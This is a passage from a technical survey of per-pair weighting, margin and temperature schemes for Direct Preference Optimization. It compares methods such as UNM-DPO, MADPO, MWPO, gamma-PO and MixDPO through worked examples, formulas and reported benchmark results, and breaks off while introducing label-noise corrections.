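DPO's built-in weight depends on how wrong the policy is about a pair, regardless of how much better the preferred response is. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this problem using two pairs and a coefficient of 0.05 in the role of β. In the first pair, the better solution scores 10 points higher, and the policy gives both solutions almost the same probability. In the second, the better solution scores only 0.01 points higher, but the policy's log-probability for it is 50 lower than for the worse one.

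The policy gives the correct order a probability of 50% in the 10-point pair and 8% in the 0.01-point pair. The pushes are therefore 0.50 and 0.92, so the largest update goes to an error that costs almost nothing. To correct this, Zhang and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by

w = 1 + λ d / d̄,

where d̄ is the average reward gap in the batch and λ sets the strength of the weighting. If the batch contains only these two pairs and λ = 1, the weights are about 3 and 1, and the pushes become 1.50 and 0.93. The 10-point pair now has the larger effect.

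DPO is arguably partly right about the near-tie. If two solutions are almost equally good, the policy should give each about a 50% chance of winning, far from the current 8%. The push is a real correction until the policy reaches 50%, and only after that does it train in a false distinction. A multiplier alone does not stop the push there, but the version that Zhang and colleagues used in their experiments does, because it combines the multiplier with a soft label by adding a term of weight 1 for the opposite order. The best gap is then log w, about 1.1 for the 10-point pair and 0.002 for the near-tie.

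Even so, a policy meant to produce good answers gains little from the correction, because choosing the slightly worse solution loses only 0.01 points. Training on the other pair is more useful.

All the evidence for this method comes from combinatorial optimization, where a model chooses which places to visit on a limited travel budget or which items to pack into a limited space. On route problems with 100 locations, the size used in training, weighting raised the average reward only from 33.26 to 33.29. On problems with 500 locations, which the policies had not trained on, the weighted policy scored 74.9 and the unweighted one 35.7. A computer can calculate the reward exactly in these problems, but for text, d is an estimate, and any error in it also changes the weight.

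### Margins from comparisons between preferences

DPO-PoP, the method of Chittepu and colleagues, infers a margin for each pair from judgements about which of two preferences is stronger. On UltraFeedback, it did better than DPO with no margin, with one fixed margin, and with margins taken from the dataset's scores. If ranking preferences by strength is enough to beat margins based on the scores, the exact size of the scores may add little beyond noise.

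They also found that a model can classify more test pairs correctly by learning the weak preferences better and the strong ones less well, but its own responses then get worse. This happens because test accuracy counts every pair equally, while large errors do more harm to the quality of a model's responses. The choice of which preferences to compare affects this balance, so they propose one sampling strategy for test accuracy and another for response quality. The finding supports giving strong preferences more weight when the aim is better responses, provided that the judgements of strength are right.

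### A separate scale for each prompt

A grade of 3 may mean something different on a vague question than on a clear one. UNM-DPO (uncertainty-normalized margin DPO), which Khorasani and colleagues introduced in September 2026, therefore combines the human grade, used as the margin γ, with a learned scale s between 0.5 and 2 for each prompt. Its two versions apply the margin and scale in the two orders already described; *advantage-only* uses Δ/s − γ, and *whole-residual* uses (Δ − γ)/s. The whole-residual version requires the same gap for every prompt, which is appropriate if "much better" stands for a fixed amount of quality. The advantage-only version requires a gap that grows with s, which is appropriate if "much better" means "better by much more than the usual uncertainty on this question".

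The table compares them for a grade of 3, on a clear prompt and an unclear one.

| | Gap required | Push at Δ = 0 | Push at Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage-only, clear prompt (s = 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.91 | 0.09 |
| Advantage-only, unclear prompt (s = 2) | 6 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Whole-residual, clear prompt (s = 0.5) | 3 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Whole-residual, unclear prompt (s = 2) | 3 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

At the start, both versions make updates at least four times as large for the clear prompt as for the unclear one. By Δ = 3, the advantage-only version has almost stopped updating on the clear prompt and mainly widens the gap on the unclear one towards 6. The whole-residual version still updates mostly on the clear prompt.

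One comparison is not enough to determine both the gap Δ and the scale s, even when the margin γ is known. If t = (Δ − γ)/s is 1.5 and the margin is 1, the gap could be 2.5 with a scale of 1, or 4 with a scale of 2.

A second comparison of the same responses with a different grade can determine both the scale s and the gap. If a margin of 1 gives t = 1.5 and a margin of 3 gives t = 0.5, the two values of t differ by 1. Since the gap is the same in both comparisons, this difference must equal (3 − 1)/s, so the scale is 2 and the gap is 4.

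Three responses can also be enough to calculate the scale. Suppose A beats B by a margin of 1 and B beats C by a margin of 1. If A beats C by 2, the margins match the differences between fixed quality scores, and the scale remains unknown. If A beats C by only 1, no set of quality scores can reproduce the margins, and the scale can be calculated.

Prompts in real datasets almost never meet this condition. HelpSteer2 has 6,766 usable pairs for 6,765 prompts, and none of the prompts meets it. In HelpSteer3, 12 of 22,756 prompts do. Even for those 12, the data contain only the winner and the grade, not the value of t.

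**How the method estimates the scale anyway.** Khorasani and colleagues pool information across prompts in four steps.

1. They split the prompts into five groups and train five pilot policies, each on four of the groups, with strength margins but no scale.
2. For every pair, they take the implicit reward gap from the pilot that did not train on its prompt, and compare this gap with the margin.
3. They train a small network to predict s from a numerical summary of the prompt. A gap that falls short of the margin favors a larger s, and a gap that exceeds it favors a smaller one. A constraint keeps the geometric mean of s at 1.
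4. They freeze this network and train the final policy.

An earlier version learned s together with the policy but had no such constraint, and nearly all the scales rose close to the maximum of 2. Most gaps were smaller than their margins, so dividing by a larger number reduced the loss without the policy learning anything.

The resulting scale shows where the pilots fell short, which may not be where annotators were unsure. In another variant, Khorasani and colleagues trained a network to predict from the prompt how much annotators' grades varied. Its predictions barely correlated with the actual variation (0.015), yet a policy that used the resulting scale won 54% of comparisons with DPO on 800 prompts. A higher win rate is therefore not evidence that the scale identifies unclear questions.

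This could matter for the dosing pair. If the pilots do not distinguish micrograms from milligrams, their gaps on dosing questions will fall short of the margins, and the network may assign these questions a large s. In the whole-residual version, a scale of 2 halves the push at the required gap. The method would then train less on the distinction that the pilots failed to learn, even if every annotator was certain.

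**Length distorts the scale.** The implicit reward gap sums contributions from every token, so longer responses tend to produce larger gaps. Take two prompts with the same margin and an average response length of 200 tokens. One prompt's pairs have either 100 or 300 tokens per response, and the other's have 150 or 250. Suppose the gap per token is the same everywhere and exactly right for a 200-token response.

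For the prompt with more variable lengths, the total gap is half the margin in some pairs and one and a half times the margin in others. For the other prompt, it ranges only from 0.75 to 1.25 times the margin. The fitting procedure treats the wider spread as uncertainty. Without the penalty that pulls scales towards 1, it gives the first prompt exactly twice the scale of the second, although the annotators were equally sure about both.

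The final version, ULNM-DPO-WR, therefore divides each response's log-probability ratio by the number of tokens in the response, both when fitting the scale and when training the policy. It then multiplies β by the median response length so that typical gaps keep their size.

### How much of the gain comes from strength

The length-normalized method performed best. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it won 68.00% of comparisons against DPO on 400 HelpSteer3 prompts and 65.31% on another 800, as judged by Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. The result on the larger set is more reliable, because Khorasani and colleagues had used the smaller one to choose among variants. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4.1 compared each policy's answers with those of GPT-4-Turbo, the method's length-controlled win rate was 21.62%, compared with 16.39% for DPO.

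The table lists results for the 8-billion-parameter model on the 800 prompts and on AlpacaEval. SimPO uses no reference model, averages log-probabilities over tokens, and applies the same margin to every pair.

| | Uses strength | Wins against DPO | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | 50% by definition | 16.39% |
| MMPO | Yes | 45.75% | 13.71% |
| Margin of 0.75 × grade (ODPO) | Yes | 52.81% | 17.29% |
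| Margin of 1 × grade | Yes | 54.75% | 15.72% |
| UNM-DPO, advantage-only | Yes | 53.31% | 15.80% |
| UNM-DPO, whole-residual | Yes | 55.81% | 16.98% |
| SimPO | No | 58.94% | 15.30% |
| Length-normalized margin, no learned scale | Yes | 56.56% | 17.83% |
| Length-normalized margin with learned scale | Yes | 65.31% | 21.62% |

Using preference strength alone helped little here. The two simple margins won 53% and 55% of comparisons against DPO, with confidence intervals of about ±3.4 points, and the soft label did worse than DPO. SimPO, which doesn't use the grades, did better against DPO than every strength method except the full one. The two margins differ only in a constant, but their ranking reverses between the two tests, so differences of this size are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

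The learned scale helped most when combined with length normalization. Without normalization, adding it in the whole-residual version raised the win rate from 54.75% to 55.81%. With normalization, it raised the win rate from 56.56% to 65.31%, and the policy with the learned scale beat the one without it 57.69% of the time in a direct comparison. This fits the argument that length distorts the scale. Khorasani and colleagues did not train the full method without strength margins, so how much the grades contributed to the 65.31% is unknown.

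Each main result comes from a single training run, and the full method needs five extra pilot runs. The Skywork judge does not correct for length, but this should not have helped the winning method, whose responses were 3.6% shorter than DPO's. AlpacaEval, which uses a different judge and different prompts, also supports the result.

### Setting strength against textual distance

A pair with a large difference in quality can be hard to learn from if the responses also differ in tone, length and structure, because training changes all of these together. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) therefore measures the reward margin relative to the distance between the responses. This distance-calibrated reward margin is high when the chosen response is much better than the rejected one but otherwise similar. Datasets with higher values tended to produce better models. Selecting the pairs with the highest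 values from a pool of responses also improved results on AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts.

A simplified version divides the score difference by the number of tokens that differ. Suppose a careful rater gives both the off-topic pair and the dosing pair a score difference of 3. If the responses in the off-topic pair differ in 200 tokens, its value is 0.015. The responses in the dosing pair differ only in the unit, which is one token, so its value is 3. The dosing pair deserves a high value because the unit is the only thing the policy can learn from it.

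Suppose instead that the rater overlooks the unit, and small random errors in scoring produce a difference of 0.1. The dosing pair still gets a value of 0.1, well above the off-topic pair. Much the same happens with the phrasing pair, which gets 0.025 if it also has a random difference of 0.1 and differs in four tokens. Dividing by a small distance magnifies errors in the score along with real differences. Distance can identify pairs in which a few words determine which response is better, but the rater still has to know whether those words are important.

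### When a small rated gap has large consequences

All these methods assume that a model can learn little from a pair with a small d. The table tests this assumption by listing the push on the dosing pair at Δ = 0, where plain DPO gives 0.50. One column assumes the rater missed the unit and recorded a difference of 0.1, and the other assumes the rater noticed it and recorded 3. The soft label uses c = 2.2, and the last row assumes λ = 1 and an average difference of 1.

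| How d enters the loss | Unit missed (d = 0.1) | Unit noticed (d = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Margin d | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Margin log d | 0.09 | 0.75 |
| Soft label σ(2.2d) | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Multiplier d | 0.05 | 1.50 |
| Multiplier 1 + d | 0.55 | 2.00 |

If the rater misses the unit, a margin of d and a multiplier of 1 + d are no worse than plain DPO. The other three options remove most of the pair's influence. The soft label also sets a target of 0.55, so once the policy prefers the correct dose with more than 55% probability, the pair pushes it back towards indifference between a normal dose and a thousandfold overdose.

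A weak push and a target near one half are right for the phrasing pair. But if both pairs have d = 0.1, any formula that uses only d must treat them the same way.

A careful rater would catch the wrong unit, but even an accurate rating can record a small gap between answers when the difference has serious consequences. Suppose two answers about a common painkiller are equally clear, but only one warns of a dangerous interaction with a drug that one reader in a thousand takes. A rater who scores usefulness to a typical reader will correctly record a small difference, and the methods above will give the pair little weight, even though the warning is the most important sentence in the answer for a reader who takes the other drug.

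Developers can reduce this problem by asking raters how much the worse answer could harm someone who acts on it, rather than how much better the other answer is. The dosing and painkiller pairs would then get high grades and the phrasing pair a low one. But these grades are only useful if the raters know enough about medicine to recognise the danger.

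## Weights from how well the model separates the pair

A weight can also come from a model's behavior, without any rating. If the policy or a reward model barely distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one, the pair is hard for that model. This measure could identify a dosing pair that a careless rater scored as a near-tie, but it could just as easily identify the phrasing pair, which is hard because there is nothing in it to learn.

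Designers disagree about whether to give hard pairs more or less weight, and methods that adjust the temperature do both at different stages of training.

### One temperature for each batch

In 2024, Wu, Xie and colleagues reported that the best temperature depends on the pair. Pairs with a large reward gap did best with a high β, while pairs with a small gap needed a low β. Their method, β-DPO, adjusts the temperature for every batch, the group of pairs that the policy processes in one training step. Let h_θ be a pair's gap in log-probability ratio, so that Δ = βh_θ, and let h̄ be its average over the batch. As *Margin Adaptive DPO* restates it, the rule is

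β_batch = β [1 + m(h̄ − h₀)],

where m lies between 0 and 1 and h₀ is a fixed threshold. With β = 0.1, m = 0.5 and h₀ = 0, a batch that averages 1 trains at a temperature of 0.15, and a batch that averages −1 trains at 0.05.

The same paper describes a low β as aggressive. A low β does allow a wider final gap, but learning starts more slowly because the push at Δ = 0 is proportional to β. In this example, the hard batch starts with about a third of the easy batch's push, but its optimal gap in log-probability ratio is three times as wide. With a fixed low β, hard pairs would therefore have less weight than easy pairs at first and more later. β-DPO recalculates β at every step, so β rises as the policy learns.

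β-DPO also filters each batch. It scores every pair with a bell curve centred on h₀ and draws a smaller batch at random, favoring high scores. A pair two standard deviations from the centre has only 14% of the maximum score, whether the policy finds it very easy or strongly contradicts its label.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* proposes an alternative, MADPO, and makes three objections to β-DPO:

- **One temperature has to suit a mixed batch.** If an off-topic pair has h_θ = 3 and a dosing pair has −3, they average zero, and both train at the base β.
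- **The temperature can become negative.** This happens when h̄ falls below h₀ − 1/m, which is −2 in the example above. At h̄ = −3, β_batch is −0.05, and the loss then rewards the policy for preferring the rejected response.
- **Filtering discards useful pairs.** The pairs that the policy gets most wrong may be mislabelled, but they may also be the ones it most needs.

A lower limit on β would easily answer the second objection by keeping β positive. The first objection matters more than the example suggests. If batches contain 128 randomly drawn pairs, their averages vary only about an eleventh as much as individual pairs do, so at any point in training most batches get nearly the same β. β-DPO then works more like a schedule that raises β over time than like a weight on hard pairs.

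### A reward model's gap as a weight

MADPO gives each pair its own weight. It first trains a reward model on the preference pairs and freezes it. The reward gap h between the chosen and the rejected response then determines a factor

c = c_min + (c_max − c_min) / {1 + [(c_max − 1)/(1 − c_min)] e^(λ(|h| − τ))}.

This factor is close to c_max for small gaps, equals 1 at |h| = τ and approaches c_min for large gaps. The constant λ sets how sharp the transition is. MADPO multiplies the pair's DPO loss by

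w = σ(ch)/σ(h) if h > −τ, and w = 1 otherwise.

The table uses c_max = 4 and τ = 7, which are values from several of the paper's tests, and c_min = 0.5 and λ = 1, which are chosen for illustration. A negative h means that the reward model scores the rejected response higher than the preferred one.

| Reward gap h | Factor c | Weight w |
|---|---|---|
| −7 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| −2 | 3.9 | 0.004 |
| −0.5 | 4.0 | 0.32 |
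| 0 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 1.13 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.99 |

MADPO acts largely as a filter that removes labels that conflict with the reward model, although the paper describes it as amplifying hard pairs and dampening easy ones. Hard pairs can't gain much weight, because for positive h, σ(ch) is below 1 and σ(h) is above one half, which keeps the weight below 2. The largest change is to pairs whose labels mildly conflict with the reward model. At h = −2, a pair loses more than 99% of its weight.

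This filter widens the policy's gap. Suppose the reward model gives one response a 73% chance of winning, a gap of 1. Labels that favor that response get a weight of 1.34 and labels against it get 0.07, so the policy's best gap becomes 3.9, or 98%. If the reward model is right, the policy learns a subtle preference that it might otherwise miss. But if the reward model slightly prefers the wrong dose in the dosing pair, the correct label keeps only a third of its weight.

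The rule for h ≤ −τ prevents the weight from exploding. Without it, w would grow roughly as e^((c_min − 1)h), which is about 150 at h = −10. In a stress test, 30% of the training pairs, all with large reward gaps, had their labels reversed. Gradients became orders of magnitude larger without the rule and stayed close to those of DPO with it. An odd consequence of the rule is that a pair gets almost no weight if the reward model's scores slightly contradict its label, but keeps its full weight if they contradict it very strongly.

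The same rule nearly cancels the dampening of easy pairs. Because the opposite label has a weight of 1, a weight of w on an easy pair lowers its best gap from h to h + log w. The weight never falls below one half, so a gap of 10 shrinks to no lower than 9.3.

The experiments used 97,712 human comparisons of Reddit summaries and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. Gemini 3 Flash judged summaries of 1,000 held-out posts, reading each pair in both orders, and a win counted only if both verdicts agreed. The results are net win rates, wins minus losses, over five levels of sampling randomness:

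- Against DPO, MADPO scored between +30.9% and +35.0%.
- Against β-DPO, it scored between +2.2% and +11.3%, with the largest lead at the highest randomness.
- Against IPO, a variant of DPO that gives every pair the same target gap, it scored between +64.8% and +68.0%.

A version that changed only the weights of pairs with |h| < τ beat the untrained model by 80.0% to 83.0%, compared with 42.0% to 44.9% for DPO. A version that only dampened easy pairs reached 48.3% to 52.4%. The paper concludes that learning aggressively from hard pairs matters most. But the first version also removes contradicted labels, so the experiment does not separate the two effects.

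The results also depend on other settings. With β fixed at 0.1, the full method beat the untrained model by about 39% at c_max = 2 and 58.7% at c_max = 6, compared with 80% for the tuned version. The paper acknowledges that all the results come from one model family and one task.

### Less weight for pairs the policy doubts

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MWPO*, start from the opposite view. When two responses are similar, they argue, the label is more likely to be noise, so the policy should learn more from pairs it already separates. They multiply the DPO loss by σ(Δ)^α, where α is between 0 and 1, and treat this weight as a constant when computing the gradient. The push becomes

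σ(Δ)^α σ(−Δ).

DPO's gradient factor, σ(−Δ), keeps rising as Δ falls and the policy's ranking of the pair gets worse, whereas the new gradient factor peaks at Δ = log α and then declines. With α = 0.5, the peak is at Δ ≈ −0.69, where the policy gives the labelled winner a one-in-three chance of being preferred.

| | Δ = −4 | Δ = −2 | Δ = 0 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
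| With σ(Δ)^0.5 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Easy pairs keep almost the same weight as in DPO, and hard pairs get less. The weight falls most for pairs where the policy strongly prefers the rejected response. This limits the harm from wrong labels, but it also makes the policy's mistakes harder to correct. If the policy strongly prefers milligrams in the dosing pair, the correct label has little effect.

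The weight also makes the policy more certain than the annotators. Because the weight changes when the label flips, the balance condition becomes p/(1 − p) = e^((1 − α)Δ), where p is the share of annotators who prefer the first response. The best gap Δ is therefore logit(p)/(1 − α). If 70% of annotators prefer the first response and α = 0.6, the best gap is 2.1 instead of 0.85, which corresponds to a preference probability of 89% instead of 70%. At α = 1, the gap would grow without limit.

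Long responses tend to have larger implicit reward gaps, and Xu and colleagues found that σ(Δ)^α alone improved win rates but made answers longer. The full method therefore adds a second weight, σ(0.01 × (length of rejected − length of chosen))^(1 − α), which favors pairs whose chosen response is shorter. In the balance condition, this weight adds 0.01 to the best gap for every token by which a response is shorter. If annotators are evenly split between two responses, the policy should favor one that is 100 tokens shorter with 73% probability.

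On Mistral-7B, the full method reached a length-controlled win rate of 23.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 15.1% for DPO, and its answers were 9.4% shorter. It also beat DPO on three other models. On the smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the win rate rose only from 11.2% to 12.9%, and this gain depended on the settings. Changing the length constant from 0.01 to 0.025 reduced the win rate to 9.8%, and combining the two weights by an arithmetic mean reduced it to 10.2%, both below DPO's 11.2%.

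Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, also favor clear pairs, but through a margin. Their method, γ-PO, sets a margin γ for each pair in a batch by minimizing the loss −log σ(Δ − γ) plus a penalty for unequal margins. Reducing a margin lowers the loss most where Δ is small, so ambiguous pairs get smaller margins than clear ones.

For example, suppose every pair starts with a margin of 1. An ambiguous pair at Δ = 0 then has a push of 0.73, and a clear pair at Δ = 3 has a push of 0.12. If γ-PO lowers the ambiguous pair's margin to 0.5 and raises the clear pair's to 1.5, the pushes become 0.62 and 0.18. The ambiguous pair's push falls from about six times the clear pair's to about three times.

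Sun and colleagues compared γ-PO with β-DPO on four models. Each model wrote five responses to each prompt, and a reward model selected the best and the worst as a pair. The table gives the average of three win rates, two from AlpacaEval 2 and one from Arena-Hard. The "uniform soft label" assumes the same rate of wrong labels for every pair, so it does not distinguish hard pairs from easy ones.

| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
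|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.7 | 19.9 | 64.6 | 39.5 |
| Uniform soft label | 42.0 | 20.7 | 64.4 | 44.2 |
| β-DPO | 42.9 | 20.5 | 65.0 | 41.6 |
| γ-PO applied to DPO | 42.0 | 21.0 | 67.6 | 45.7 |

Both adaptive methods beat DPO on every model, although β-DPO lowers the temperature for hard batches and γ-PO lowers the margin for hard pairs. Most differences are small compared with the standard errors, which are about 1.2 to 1.5 points for the AlpacaEval scores. γ-PO's largest gain is 6.2 points, on Qwen2.5-7B, but the uniform soft label gained 4.7 points on the same model without identifying hard pairs.

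### Opposite uses of the temperature

In mathematics, a program can check the answer, so a hard pair is unlikely to have the wrong label. *Plug-and-Play Training Framework for Preference Optimization* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives more weight to questions that the model keeps getting wrong. A program can also check answers in medical calculation, the domain of a weighted loss called wDPO.

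They sample 16 answers to each question and count the correct and incorrect ones. The chosen response is one of the model's correct solutions, or the reference solution if it has none, and the rejected response contains its most frequent wrong answer. The weight is

w = 1 + (wrong answers / correct answers) / 16,

or 1 + (wrong answers / 16) if no answer is correct. A question that the model fails every time gets a weight of 2. With one correct answer the weight is 1.94, with four it is 1.19, and with eight it is 1.06. The scheme therefore mainly affects questions that the model almost never solves.

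The weight multiplies Δ, so it acts as a per-pair temperature that speeds up early learning on hard pairs but narrows their final gap.

Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, also want to emphasise hard pairs, but their formula gives them less weight. The models they train answer questions about images and sometimes describe objects that are not there. To estimate a pair's difficulty, they use two existing models without further training. One is CLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image, and the other calculates how likely each response is, given the image and the question.

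For each of these models, Qiu and colleagues subtract the rejected response's score from the chosen one's and convert the difference to a scale from 0 to 1. They average the two results, giving more weight to the model that more often ranks the training pairs correctly, and add 1. They then multiply Δ by this factor, which ranges from 1 for the hardest pairs to 2 for the easiest.

The table compares the two schemes at the extremes.

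| | Factor | Push at Δ = 0 | Push at Δ = 2 | Final gap relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling, hard pair | 2 | 1.00 | 0.04 | Half |
| Repeated sampling, easy pair | 1 | 0.50 | 0.12 | Same |
| DA-DPO, hard pair | 1 | 0.50 | 0.12 | Same |
| DA-DPO, easy pair | 2 | 1.00 | 0.04 | Half |

In DA-DPO, an easy pair starts with twice the weight of a hard one. At equal Δ, the hard pair gets more weight only once Δ exceeds 0.88, where the policy gives the correct order a probability of 71%. DA-DPO therefore limits how far the policy moves on easy pairs, while the sampling scheme speeds up early learning on hard ones.

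Qiu and colleagues tested the effect on held-out pairs, which they sorted into four groups by difficulty. Rewards for the easiest group grew more slowly than in DPO, and the gap in rewards between the easiest and hardest groups was smaller throughout training. This is expected from the formula, since a higher temperature restrains the policy on easy pairs. The smaller gap does not show that the policy learned the hard pairs better.

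The sampling scheme produced small gains. Ma and colleagues combined it with DPO and three variants on three models and tested each combination on 500 competition problems. The weights improved accuracy in eight of the twelve cases, made no difference in two and reduced it in two. The average gain was 0.6 points. The best result with DPO was an increase from 55.8% to 57.6%, which is nine more problems. That model's accuracy did not change on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems.

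### Weighting by what the policy would write

WPO (weighted preference optimization), which Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2024, addresses a different problem, which is that preference datasets often contain responses from older or different models. A policy gains little from learning which of two responses is better if it would never write either one. WPO gives more weight to pairs whose responses are likely under the current policy, which makes training on old data more like training on fresh samples from that policy.

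Between two pairs with the same Δ, WPO gives more weight to the one whose responses the policy is more likely to write. A likely pair can be easy or hard, so this weight does not measure difficulty. It also does not depend on whether the pair's label is reliable.

In Xu and colleagues' comparison, WPO reached 23.5% on AlpacaEval 2 with Mistral-7B, almost the same as their own method's 23.8% and far above DPO's 15.1%. Much of the possible gain on this dataset may therefore have little to do with difficulty. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, however, WPO scored 33.0% and DPO 43.1%. That model trained on pairs built from newly sampled responses, which leaves less for WPO to correct but does not explain a loss of ten points. Tuning may have contributed, since the search ranges Xu and colleagues published omit WPO.

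### Moving the closest pairs to SFT

In February 2026, Pang and colleagues proposed removing hard pairs from DPO altogether. In their study, *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, win rates fell as training moved from pairs with large rating gaps to pairs with small ones. Models trained on the closest pairs also learned more slowly and ranked fewer pairs correctly.

They suspect a problem called likelihood displacement. DPO only controls the difference between two log-probabilities, so it can lower the probability of both responses, as long as the rejected one falls faster. They argue this is more likely when the responses are similar. SFT avoids it by raising the probability of the chosen response directly.

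Their method, MixDPO, shares its name with the unrelated paper mentioned earlier. It sorts the pairs in UltraFeedback from the largest rating gap to the smallest and trains with DPO until the gap falls below 0.5. It then uses SFT on the chosen responses of the remaining 7,387 pairs. The table gives win rates for LLaMA-3-8B, including two versions that moved more pairs to SFT.

| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
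|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.7% | 10.2% | 3.9% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| SFT for gaps below 0.5 | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% |
| SFT for gaps below 1 (18,653 pairs) | 6.5% | 25.5% | Not reported |
| SFT for gaps below 1.5 (30,653 pairs) | 3.8% | 2.6% | Not reported |

MixDPO clearly outperformed DPO on AlpacaEval but did worse on Arena-Hard. On Mistral-7B, it raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 5.1% to 7.7% and left the Arena-Hard score almost unchanged.

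The benefit is limited to the closest pairs. When the researchers moved half the data to SFT, the length-controlled win rate returned to its level before preference training. Pairs with gaps between 0.5 and 1.5 may therefore be useful in DPO, even though they are closer than average. But the extra SFT may also have lowered the win rate, which fell to 0.3% when the researchers used SFT alone on all the chosen responses.

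A further test raises doubts about how general the result is. The researchers swapped the closest tenth of the pairs with the next-closest tenth, so that DPO received the closest pairs and SFT the next-closest. The length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4% to 8.7%, a large drop for a swap between neighbouring groups. The drop supports the claim that the closest pairs need different treatment, but it could also mean that results vary a lot between runs.

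They also selected the hard pairs by two other measures. The length-controlled win rate was 7.1% when they used the gap between a reward model's scores for the two responses and 8.8% when they used the distance between the responses' embeddings, both below DPO's. These runs used a tenth of the main run's learning rate, so the comparison is not entirely fair to the other measures.

SFT is harmless for the phrasing pair, since either sentence is a good answer, but for the dosing pair it teaches the correct unit less effectively than DPO does. The words before the unit are identical in both responses, so their contributions to Δ cancel and DPO concentrates on the unit and the words after it. SFT trains equally on every word of the correct response and never uses the response with the wrong unit.

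### Why the results conflict

The table summarises what each method does to a hard pair, as that method defines one.

| Method | Measure of difficulty | Effect on hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| β-DPO, temperature | Policy's gap, averaged over the batch | Less push at first, wider final gap |
| β-DPO, filter | Policy's gap | Less likely to train on pairs far below h₀ |
| MADPO | Reward model's gap | Up to twice the weight if the model agrees with the label, usually much less if it disagrees |
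| MWPO | Policy's gap | Less weight |
| γ-PO | Policy's gap | Smaller margin, so less push |
| Repeated sampling | Share of wrong answers | More push at first, narrower final gap |
| DA-DPO | Scores from two existing models | Less push at first, wider final gap |
| MixDPO | Gap between ratings | SFT instead of DPO |

MADPO, MWPO and β-DPO's filter all sharply reduce the weight of most pairs that a model ranks in the opposite order from the label, although MADPO is presented as favoring hard pairs and MWPO as favoring easy ones. MADPO and MWPO also make the policy more confident than the annotators about close pairs. Their weights differ mainly on pairs that a model ranks correctly by a small gap, where the difference is a factor of about two.

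**A label can be reliable even when the gap is small.** A reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, so a gap of 0.5 can reflect a weak but consistent preference across many similar pairs. When a language model rates the two responses, it judges each one only once, so a slightly different judgement could reverse a small gap. This could explain why MADPO benefits from small reward gaps while Pang and colleagues find that small rating gaps harm DPO. In mathematics, the label can be certain even when the question is hard for the model, so extra weight carries less risk.

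**Difficulty measures select different pairs.** Pang and colleagues found that pairs with larger rating gaps tended to have larger reward gaps, but that the responses in those pairs were closer together in embedding distance. A method that upweights similar responses would therefore choose quite different pairs from one that upweights close ratings.

Differences in data and labels cannot fully explain these results. β-DPO and γ-PO trained on the same pairs and used the same measure, yet both improved on DPO despite treating hard pairs differently. DPO's default settings may have been too strong or too weak for all pairs, so that any change in the right direction helped. The success of the uniform soft label on Qwen2.5-7B also suggests this.

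It is also unclear whether γ-PO works by suppressing wrong labels. If it did, its advantage should grow as labels get worse. Sun and colleagues added γ-PO to SimPO on Mistral-7B and flipped some of the labels at random. SimPO with γ-PO beat plain SimPO by 2.1 points with the original labels, 1.4 points with 10% flipped and 1.6 points with 20% flipped.

A more direct test would keep the data, the difficulty measure and the average weight the same, but reverse which pairs get the high weights. If both versions beat DPO, the gain would not come from identifying hard pairs. The closest existing comparison is between β-DPO and γ-PO, but β-DPO changes the temperature and γ-PO changes the margin, so comparing them cannot show which pairs deserve more weight.

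## Telling a subtle preference from a wrong label

A policy can rank two responses in the opposite order from the label for at least four reasons:

- **A hard lesson.** The label on the dosing pair is right, but the policy has not learned that doctors prescribe the drug in micrograms.
- **A labelling error.** The annotator overlooked the unit or clicked the wrong response.
- **A forced tie.** The annotator had to choose between the two parcel sentences.
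- **A minority view.** The annotator is one of the 40% who find the shorter condolence message cold.

Ideally, a correct label that is hard to learn would keep its full weight, a wrong label would count in reverse, a tie would pull Δ towards zero, and a minority view would count in proportion to the number of people who hold it. But all four look the same in the data, as a single label that the policy contradicts.

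### What a single label can reveal

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, which introduced the method RW-DPO in October 2026, calculates how well anyone could detect a reversed label. Suppose we know the true gap d between two responses, here meaning the log-odds that an annotator prefers the first, and a coin toss decides whether to reverse the label. The best rule is to call the label reversed whenever it names the worse response. Its error rate is

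1 / (1 + e^|d|).

The rule is wrong 40% of the time at d = 0.4, hardly better than guessing, and 5% of the time at d = 3. When the preference is subtle, a label from someone who honestly chose the worse response looks just like a reversed label.

Most datasets contain fewer reversed labels than this, so a contradiction is weaker evidence of an error. If 20% of labels are reversed, Bayes' rule implies that a label marking the worse response as better has only a 27% probability of being reversed at d = 0.4, but 83% at d = 3. A policy in training is even less able to identify reversed labels, because it has only an estimate of d.

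Finding every reversed label in a dataset of n pairs requires gaps of about log n. For 20,000 pairs, the gap must be about 10, which corresponds to odds of roughly 20,000 to 1 in favor of the better response.

### One error rate for every pair

The simplest corrections don't try to identify the wrong labels. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023, gives every pair the same soft label 1 − ε, where ε is the assumed share of wrong labels. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduced rDPO, which uses

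L = [−(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) + ε log σ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ε).

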